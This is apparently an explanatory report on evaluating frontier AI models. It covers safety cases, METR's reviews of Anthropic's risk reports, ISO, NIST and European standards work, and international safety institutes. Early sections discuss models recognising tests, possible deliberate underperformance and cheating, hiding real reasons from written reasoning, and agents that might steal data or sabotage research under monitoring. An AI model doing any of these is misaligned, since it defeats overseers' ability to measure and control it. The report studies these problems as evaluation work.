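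A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can be dangerous too. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation, but the targets were real. An institute would therefore want to know how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested and when it believes it is not, including when that belief is wrong.

Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work, reading the model's reasoning, or looking in its internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. This method becomes less useful if a model learns to leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning.

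### How does a safety case work?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This is more useful to an institute than a company's test results with no explanation of what they mean. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil already ask operators for safety cases.

The UK institute has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024. With the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, its staff wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous hacking ability. A simplified case of this type might look like this:

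- Claim: a novice cannot use the model to take over a protected company network.
- Argument: to take over the network, an attacker has to move from the first computer to others. The novice cannot do this alone, and the model cannot do it either.
- Evidence: after a week of elicitation, the model failed at this step in all 100 runs on a cyber range. In a separate trial, novices with the model got no further than novices without it.
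- Weakest link: the range may be harder to attack than many real networks, so the model might still succeed against a small firm with old software.

An institute can decide what to test next by finding the weakest step in the written argument that a model is safe. In this case, it would build a second range that imitates a badly protected firm, because it would learn more from that than from another 1,000 runs on the first range. Without a written argument, testers might easily spend their few days with the model repeating the company's strongest test.

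The institute's researchers later sketched safety cases for models that do have dangerous abilities. In one, they argue that monitoring and other controls would stop an AI agent from stealing data, even if it tried. In another, they argue that a particular way of training an agent that does AI research would keep it from sabotaging the work. The second case depends on solving several open research problems.

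A long argument can be weaker than it looks. If it has five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is only 59%. Several pieces of evidence for the same step make that step stronger, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. The part on misalignment, where models act against people's intentions, makes eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four pieces of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It describes what each piece shows in weaker terms, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

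Suppose each of the four would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if a model could fool all of them in the same way, the chance of all four missing it would stay at 30%. Test recognition could also distort the results from earlier models as well as current ones. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and concedes that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

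### How METR checked Anthropic's report

Anthropic's report concluded that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in the company's previous report. METR reviewed this part of the report and published its findings on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had left out of the public one. They ran no new tests and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. The reviewers say the company cut nothing, and that its comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions.

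METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic had shown that its training or safeguards worked. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe whatever it might be inclined to do, so METR could accept the conclusion without settling how well the models were aligned.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples in the internal version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

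A finding that rests on a model's limited ability also goes out of date quickly. METR published its review more than three months after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. If each new model is more capable, METR will have to make the argument again for each one, and at some point the argument will no longer work.

METR had much more information for a second review, which covered the risk that AI might take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

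Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's latest findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it to keep rival developers from getting information that could help them move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

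### What would a government need to do the same?

METR is a non-profit with no legal powers, and it can check Anthropic's safety claims because Anthropic lets it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

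The October review is some, but not strong, evidence against the charge of closeness. METR criticised Anthropic's methods while the company held a veto, but it also agreed that the risk was low. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but an AI company can make its evaluators leave, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

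METR's experience is a useful guide to what a government would have to ask for. For its first review of this kind, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had the full report, Anthropic's internal review, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. The table compares this access with that in METR's later work.

| METR's review | What METR could see | What it concluded |
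|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, written answers and interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some unpublished material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report showed it |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
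| Automated research, November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive unpublished data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

Access has since deepened. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and workspace. According to Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, though the November studies show that it can still remove confidential details.

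To match this, a government would need the same documents and working access, the right to question engineers, and a rule that stopped the company from ending the arrangement when the findings became awkward. Burnham seems to have something similar in mind. One of the four principles he set out on 30 November, according to the transcript Byrne published, was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks.

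Staffing would be a serious obstacle. Putting six people at each of five companies would take 30 people, the entire staff of the US centre. They would need to understand training, security and statistics well enough to disagree with the companies' own experts. The UK institute is larger, but its staff are already busy testing new models and doing research.

A government would also have to change what it checks. Institutes have concentrated on testing one model shortly before release, whereas METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising. One reason is that a company can use a model internally without releasing it. Anthropic's August report covers one such model, called only "Model 2". An institute that waits for a release would never examine such a model, although the developer may already be giving it access to valuable systems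 and using it to help build its successor.

Governments have one advantage over METR. They can give reviewers security clearance and punish leaks, so a company has less reason to hide commercial secrets from the reviewers. These reviewers would work for the public, though the public would still have to trust their conclusions.

### What the UK institute says about current methods

The UK institute has been frank about how little current methods can establish. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on the gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. It makes sense to include training because a developer can introduce a fault months before outside testers see the model, and a short test of the finished model may not reveal it.

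The institute's directors went further in their 29 November letter to Burnham, which The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes in part. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They stressed their uncertainty, but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

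De Zoete and Burnikell were writing about future systems, and the techniques may still work despite the lack of evidence that they will. But that lack is a concern, because METR said it accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of what the models could not yet do. Once models can do those things, companies will need the good evidence about safeguards and alignment that the institute could not find.

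### Can partial evidence still justify a release?

Many people in the field would say that no company can prove a model safe and that release decisions do not require proof. Medicines regulators approve drugs that will harm a few patients because the benefits are larger and doctors can watch for side effects. Similarly, a company can release a model to a small group, monitor it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

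METR's May 2026 review shows how partial evidence can be enough. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to rely on.

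METR still concluded that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results and because nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that the model had automated any key area of research. Each piece of evidence was imperfect, but together they justified the conclusion, which the company's own argument had not done.

The absence of public reports is good evidence that a released model lacks a particular ability. Many people use the model, and if it could do the work of a research team, somebody would probably have noticed and said so. The absence of reports is weaker evidence that a model isn't hiding its behaviour, or that criminals haven't found a way past its filters.

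The amount of evidence needed also depends on the cost of a failure. After 100 clean trials, the bound allows up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. These would cost £300,000 in total at £10 each, which a company might accept for a useful product, but £300 billion at £10 million each. The same test result could justify releasing a model that drafts letters but be far too weak for one that runs a power network.

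Partial evidence is also easier to defend when a company can reverse its decision to release a model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters or cut off access within hours of an incident. It cannot do either once it has published the weights, so an institute has good reason to ask for much stronger evidence before publication.

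## How do test methods become standards?

A test method becomes a standard when the members of a recognised body agree on a written version of it. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that can take three years or more. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI work and lets the company choose its own tests. No international standard yet explains how to test whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The closest substitutes are American guidance documents, which are voluntary and mostly still drafts.

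### Who writes AI standards?

ISO shares its AI work with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical and electronic standards. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. ISO listed six published standards from the committee in December 2020 and now counts 59 that contribute to the UN's broad development goals.

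Europe has a similar arrangement, in which CEN writes general standards, CENELEC writes electrical ones, and the two share an AI committee called JTC 21. Their members are national standards bodies, including Britain's, which remained a member after Brexit. A third European body, ETSI, began in telecommunications and lets companies join directly.

ETSI can be much faster than the other standards bodies. In January 2025 the British government published a code of practice on AI cybersecurity, and by April ETSI had issued a technical specification based on it. Such a specification needs the agreement of ETSI's members but not national votes. ETSI later turned the text into a full European standard, which did require national votes.

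NIST, the US centre's parent agency, is a government body and can publish documents without a vote. It asks for comments, then decides the final text itself. Most of its AI documents are voluntary guidance, though people often call them "NIST standards".

### The ISO route, step by step

ISO and IEC merged their separate rules into one rulebook, which took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) had announced. The proposal and approval times below come from the new rules, as quoted by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026). The committee and enquiry times come from Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a Norwegian training course on the older rules.

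| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Somebody, often a national standards body, proposes a project, and the committee votes on it | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Several months or more |
| Committee | Committee members comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks, though the committee can skip it |
| Enquiry | ISO translates the draft, and all full member countries can vote | 20 weeks |
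| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | 6 weeks, if there is a vote |
| Publication | ISO edits and publishes the standard | A few weeks |

Standard Norge puts the total time at nine to 36 months. Under the new rules, a project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, according to slides by Hamaoka (2026), who is on the team that maintains the rulebook. An idea can spend up to 24 months on the committee's list before anyone formally proposes it, so a difficult subject could take five years.

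That is slow even for software, and frontier models change faster than most software. In 2025, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold in 36 months.

Countries, not companies, vote at ISO. According to ISO, a draft passes the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries and 10 others vote, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from the participating countries, and 11 no votes from any of the 40 would block it.

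Companies influence a standard before countries vote on it, because their employees sit on the national committees that decide each country's vote and in the working groups that write the text. ISO does not pay these experts. An older edition of its rules, reproduced by Metanorma, includes experts' time and travel in the total cost of a standard, along with spending by national bodies, whose dues mainly fund the Geneva offices. An expert who gives one day a week for two years spends about 90 working days on a standard. At £800 a day, that costs the employer £72,000 before travel, which Microsoft can afford far more easily than a patients' charity can.

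### Certifying a company without testing its model

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management standard, like the quality standards many factories follow. A company that follows it has to set an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The company also has to define and document how it tests its systems, but the standard does not specify which tests to use or what score is good enough.

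A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025. It covers the firms that audit companies against 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether an auditing firm is competent.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software. Its risk register lists "misuse for hacking" and names the head of security as responsible. Company policy requires staff to give each new model a 50-question cybersecurity quiz and investigate any score above 60%. The model scores 52%. An auditor reads the register, interviews the head of security, finds the quiz result properly filed and recommends a certificate.

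The company has tested its model with a quiz, as its own documents promised. Nobody has put the model on a cyber range, given it 50 million tokens and told it to break in. It might take over the network in an afternoon. A good auditor could well ask whether the quiz is enough, but would have no agreed test to compare it with.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one of these certificates. Certification did not prevent the eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters that it disclosed in August 2026. The auditors had checked whether Anthropic had a reasonable system for managing risks, and a company with such a system can still miss a fault, so the gap does not show that they did a bad job.

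Management standards have an advantage over tests when a model changes. A test result applies to one version, but a company that has made somebody responsible for retesting should notice when the next version is more dangerous. However, a customer or minister may mistake a management certificate for evidence that someone has tested the model.

SC 42 also published a technical specification in 2022 for comparing the accuracy of systems that sort things into categories, such as software that labels X-rays as healthy or diseased. The method works because each X-ray has a correct label, so it is little help in testing an AI agent that can try many routes into a network.

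### What NIST has written so far

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also mainly about management. NIST (2026) describes it as a way to "better manage risks to individuals, organizations, and society". Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation using it assigns responsibilities, works out what could go wrong in its particular use of AI, measures those risks and acts on them. NIST does not certify anyone against it.

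Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight when a law refers to it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a company cite compliance with NIST's framework as part of a defence. Government purchasing can have a similar effect. NIST reports that the US centre has an agreement to support evaluation of AI before purchase with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. A company that wants federal customers may then find the centre's methods hard to ignore.

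The centre's own guidance deals more directly with measurement. Its January 2026 draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies and outside testing firms. It was needed because, as NIST has observed, AI evaluators often do not state precisely what they have measured.

A companion document, AI 800-3, deals with a common example of this vagueness. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the much larger set of similar questions that could have been asked. The model from earlier that solved 10 of 50 hacking tasks had a benchmark accuracy of exactly 20% on that run. Its generalised accuracy, the figure a defender cares about, could be anywhere from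 9% to 31%.

AI 800-3 recommends considering a type of statistical model that estimates the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of the AI model, as did the method the institutes used to put Kimi K3 on a common scale with other models. Evaluators treat the questions as a sample from a larger population of varying difficulty. The method can give a more precise margin of error than a plain average, and it can reveal questions that are unusually hard or easy. It can mislead if its assumptions are wrong, for example if a single ability score does not capture how an AI model's performance varies across kinds of question.

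In August 2026 NIST published another draft, which instead gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). A hospital and a bank need different tests, but if every organisation designs its own, nobody can easily compare the results, and allowing that comparison is one of the main reasons for having a standard.

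### Can NIST speed up the committees?

In March 2025, NIST announced its "zero drafts" project, an attempt to save time in developing standards. The agency picks a subject, collects comments, writes an unusually complete draft and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. NIST says people had repeatedly complained that standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help to write them. Fixing both problems at once is hard because consulting more people takes time.

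AI testing is one of the first two subjects. The planned standard would clarify terms that people use loosely, such as "testing" and "evaluation". NIST's *Outline* (2025) uses evaluation as the broad term for judging whether something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one way to do this, using a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification means checking that a system matches its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. A chatbot for nurses could pass verification because it answers within two seconds, as specified, but fail validation because the nurses cannot understand its answers.

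NIST does not plan to prescribe particular test methods, because it considers the field to be "developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". This is sensible, but it means that even a successful standard would not specify how to measure a model's hacking ability.

The project has not been especially fast either. The outline on testing was open for comments until September 2025, and NIST still listed it as an outline at the end of July 2026. The first full draft came out that month, 16 months after the project began, and it covers a different subject. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as guidance on the information that developers should publish about their AI. NIST may still save the committees time later, since they will start from a developed text.

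### Where the uplift draft could go next

The US centre's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801) is a good test of how widely guidance can be adopted. The centre released it on 24 November 2026 and will take comments for 90 days, a month longer than it allowed for the benchmark draft.

Uplift is a more promising subject for a standard than most AI tests, because medicine and psychology have decades of experience with controlled trials. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, proposed a framework of their own in May, six months before the centre's draft. They start from four questions that researchers in other fields already ask of an experiment:

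- Do the numbers support a real difference between the groups?
- Did the AI model cause the difference?
- Do the tasks measure the ability that matters?
- Would the result hold for other people, places and models?

Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle about transparency and repeatability. The biology trial with 153 novices, described earlier, would do well on the second question because it used random assignment and blind grading, but poorly on the first because so few people in either group succeeded. AI differs most from medicine on the last question. A drug stays the same during a trial and for years afterwards, while a company may replace an AI model before the researchers finish their analysis.

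After the comment period, the centre has to decide which suggestions to accept. It did not plan to publish the comments on the benchmark draft, though it warned that emails might be subject to public disclosure. Some commenters publish their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, draws on its authors' research into the reliability of AI agents. The zero drafts project puts submissions on the public record, and the centre should do the same for the uplift draft, because AI companies have an interest in how the danger of their products is measured. Readers could then see if a company asked for a shorter trial or easier conditions for the control group.

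The final version will still be American guidance. To become an international standard, it would have to pass through several more hands:

1. NIST or somebody else turns the guidance into a proposal and takes it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42.
2. INCITS/AI agrees to put the proposal to SC 42.
3. Enough countries vote for the project and offer experts to work on it. Since October the proposers also have to explain any departure from the committee's business plan, although ISO (2026) stresses that a departure is no obstacle to approval.
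4. The working group rewrites the text, and the member countries vote on it.

NIST would lose control at the second step. In its testing outline, it expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" to a national body. Other countries could change the statistics, remove the parts about weapons or reject the proposal.

If SC 42 accepted the project at the start of 2028 and used its full 36 months, the final vote would come in 2031. A technical specification, which ISO and IEC use for subjects that are still developing, would be quicker. It needs only the committee's approval and comes up for review sooner than a full standard. It is probably the better choice for a method as new as uplift testing.

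NIST may find it easier to standardise terminology, because laboratories can agree on what to call an attack long before they agree on how to measure one. In November it published another draft in the same series, which defines terms for attacks on AI systems, including agents. NIST (2026) intends the draft to inform other standards and is taking comments until 18 December.

### Shared tests instead of written methods

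Laboratories can follow the same document and still get different results, as the national institutes found when they tested models together. Another way to get comparable results is to have one laboratory run the same test on everyone's models. NIST launched a platform for this, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026.

Some participants in the platform supply tasks with data that no developer has seen, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and plans to publish a leaderboard with the scores and their uncertainty. Participation is voluntary. Developers cannot train on the answers or choose tests that favor their own models.

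NIST's evaluation program launched with only three tests and results from a single model (NIST, 2026). The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). None of these would show whether a model can break into a network. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but how quickly it gets them depends on its capacity and on who volunteers. The platform is for unclassified data, so the most sensitive weapons tests would have to happen elsewhere.

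The centre has worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, on a hidden chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Its 600 questions cover subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as how to make a particular compound. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error is roughly four points, so the best models' lead over the average is far too large to be due to chance.

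Scale also found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. This finding may be more useful to a developer than the accuracy score, because better training could fix the problem.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. DualChem provides only indirect evidence of this. A model that answers 67% of questions correctly may add little if the same answers are in a textbook, and a novice may not be able to apply a correct answer in a laboratory.

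Scale built the test, and it also sells services to AI developers. Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Because the questions are hidden, outsiders have to trust the people who wrote them. It helps a little that the government chose the subject, but it would help more if chemists with no connection to Scale or any developer reviewed the questions.

### How European standards gain legal force

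The European system gives standards more power than the American one does. It starts with the law, which says in general terms what a product must achieve, and leaves the technical detail to a harmonised standard:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular requirements in the law.
2. JTC 21 drafts them, and the national bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks each text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
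4. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

Despite the presumption, a regulator with good evidence can still act against the company. A company can also ignore the standard and prove its compliance some other way, but few will want to do the extra work.

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that date by a wide margin.

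JTC 21 started work on standards for the EU AI Act while politicians were still negotiating it, so the requirements kept changing. The committee had hoped to reuse ISO's work, but ISO/IEC 42001 is largely about the risks an organisation decides to manage, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee therefore had to write several standards from scratch, with volunteers who had other jobs. European engineers also had much less experience writing standards for fairness in hiring software than for products such as lift cables.

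In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if it did well at the enquiry stage. The first draft, on quality management, went out for enquiry that month, and the two bodies hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

That was too late for the companies that had to comply by August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems until some months after the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case the standards were never finished. The EU settled on fixed dates instead.

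| High-risk AI system | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The fixed dates are an improvement on the Commission's first idea. Many of the people who write the standards work for companies that the Act covers. If the duties had begun only when the standards were ready, any delay in writing them would have given those companies more time to comply. With fixed dates, a late standard hurts the companies too, because they have to comply without the presumption of conformity. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail.

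This delay does not directly affect the testing of frontier models, because the 2023 request covers high-risk systems and developers of general-purpose models have the code of practice for now. Harmonised standards for general-purpose models are further away. CEN and CENELEC will find them even harder to write than the standards for high-risk systems, because experts do not yet agree on how to run many of the tests.

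### Who decides, and who can read the result?

Critics object that large companies dominate the committees. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Defenders reply that these members understand the technology and that countries, not companies, cast the votes. Both points are true, but the working group settles most of the text before countries vote, and a delegate who joins at the voting stage can do little except ask for amendments.

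SC 42 lets some outside groups, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards, see its documents and take part in discussions. They cannot vote, and they still need someone who can spare 90 days. Funding that time would probably do more good than inviting them to comment again.

The paywall is harder to defend. ISO charges about 200 Swiss francs for 42001, and a company usually needs several related standards as well. Standards bodies say that sales pay for their work and keep them independent of governments and sponsors. A large company will hardly notice the price, but a journalist or a small charity might, and they are the people most likely to find a weakness that the committee missed. The argument for charging is weakest for harmonised standards, because people should be able to read the rules that regulators apply. In 2024 the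 EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to release the toy safety standards in that case. NIST's guidance is free, which is an advantage.

A third objection is that engineers end up making political decisions. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. Engineers can measure the difference, but whether it is acceptable is a question of fairness, and the working group that writes the standard is unelected. The usual answer is that a standard should specify the measurement and leave the limit to the law. That works well for uplift, but less well for the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so somebody has to decide what that means. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, but this is a clumsy way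 to debate one number in a long document.

Standards work done inside government is still subject to politics. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework. One administration could order this change at NIST, whereas ISO's member countries would have had to debate and vote on it.

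### Could a standard lock in a bad test?

Setting test methods too early is a more serious worry than setting them too slowly. If SC 42 had published a standard in 2025 that limited each attempt at a cyber task to 2.5 million tokens, the limit would have looked reasonable at the time. But judging by the UK institute's later tests with 50 million tokens, companies would now be passing an official test that understated the strongest models' ability about sevenfold, and a regulator who suspected this would have to argue against the official standard.

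Once a test method is official, developers have a reason to improve their scores on it whether or not their models become safer, and auditors have less reason to look at anything else. ISO reviews its standards regularly, but the reviews are normally several years apart.

Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks. Without an agreed method, each company chooses its own token limit, tasks and definition of success, so a minister cannot tell whether one model is safer than another or simply had an easier test. If a mediocre standard exists, people can see what is wrong with it and improve it.

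It would make sense to standardise the parts of a test method that will change slowly first. Evaluators will always need to report their test conditions and margin of error, and to assign participants randomly in uplift trials. Token limits, task sets and pass marks should stay in guidance that an agency can revise within months. NIST roughly follows this approach by standardising concepts before methods, but its testing outline is so general that a company could probably follow the resulting standard and still run a poor test. A short list of what every test report must contain would be more useful, though less ambitious.

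Standards bodies also know little about whether their standards work. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a study for NIST, sketches how they might find out. The difficulty, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, is that AI standards often lack clear metrics. For a standard on hacking tests, a fair measure would be how often a model that passed later turned out to have the ability the test was meant to detect. The institutes already collect much of this evidence when they retest released models with better tools and more computing power.

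## What do institutes in other countries do, and do their results agree?

Most of the other institutes develop tests, advise their governments and check how AI models behave in their own languages. When two or three institutes have run the same test on the same model, their scores have sometimes matched closely and sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. The known causes were ordinary choices about prompts, limits and marking. A government cannot safely rely on another country's score without knowing how the testers got it.

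### Different ways to build an institute

| Country | Form | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Office inside a government technology agency | Translated safety tests into ten languages and ran its own tests in Japanese |
| Singapore | Research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Helped lead all three joint tests of the international network |
| South Korea | Part of a state research institute, with a basis in law | Tested how AI agents handle private data |
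| Canada | Government institute that also funds outside research | Checked models' answers in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu |
| France | Partnership of existing public bodies | Contributed hacking tests and advice on testing with few resources |
| Australia | Unit of the industry department | Ran its own tests in Mandarin and tests of hacking |
| India | Hub that works through universities and other partners | Partners' research on subjects such as bias and deepfakes |
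| China | Association of existing universities, laboratories and state bodies | Represents its members in talks abroad |

None of these bodies is a regulator. They differ most in how close they are to government.

In 2024, Singapore made an existing university centre its AI safety institute instead of creating a new agency, so its testers work among academics rather than civil servants. The centre has had more influence on joint testing than Singapore's size would suggest, partly because it runs many of the tests itself.

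South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. Unlike the British and American bodies, it has a basis in law, because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute. The science ministry enforces the act, so the institute can test models without having to punish companies.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of organisations that were already working on AI safety, with no central laboratory. This structure gives it many researchers but makes it hard for foreigners to tell when it speaks for the government. The state exercises its power over companies through a separate body, the internet regulator, which requires security assessments of many public chatbots.

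A small country can also use outside researchers to do its testing. For a joint test in February 2025, before it had an institute, Australia used researchers from five groups, including a government science agency and a security company, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This is cheap and quick, but the researchers may be busy when an urgent case comes up.

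### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued its *Mission statement* (2024) when it launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fairly describes the network's earlier work, since its joint tests had always focused more on how to measure models than on whether particular models were safe.

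In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, on tests that software can mark. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists papers by individual members. Singapore's paper discusses how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it, and France's advises testers with little money to work out first which result would change a decision. The network plans to turn to AI agents next.

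It has been less active in testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counted three published joint exercises by October 2026, the last from July 2025. Since then, pairs of members have worked together, as Britain and the United States did on Kimi K3.

| Joint exercise | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mathematics, reading and knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
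| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking | Singapore, United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia, France, South Korea |

### Three laboratories and one maths test

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, almost all of which leading models could already solve. The testers knew it was too easy, but they wanted to study their own procedures.

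The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain's team and 96.4% for the United States'. The three teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, which controlled how the software picked out the model's final answer and how much the model could write before being cut off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

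On a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, the teams chose different methods on purpose. Software marks this test by comparing the words in the model's answer with those in the correct one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the answer is "Treaty of Paris" and the model writes "1783 Treaty of Paris", precision is 75%, recall is 100% and F1 is 86%. Extra words can therefore lower a model's score even when its response contains the full correct answer.

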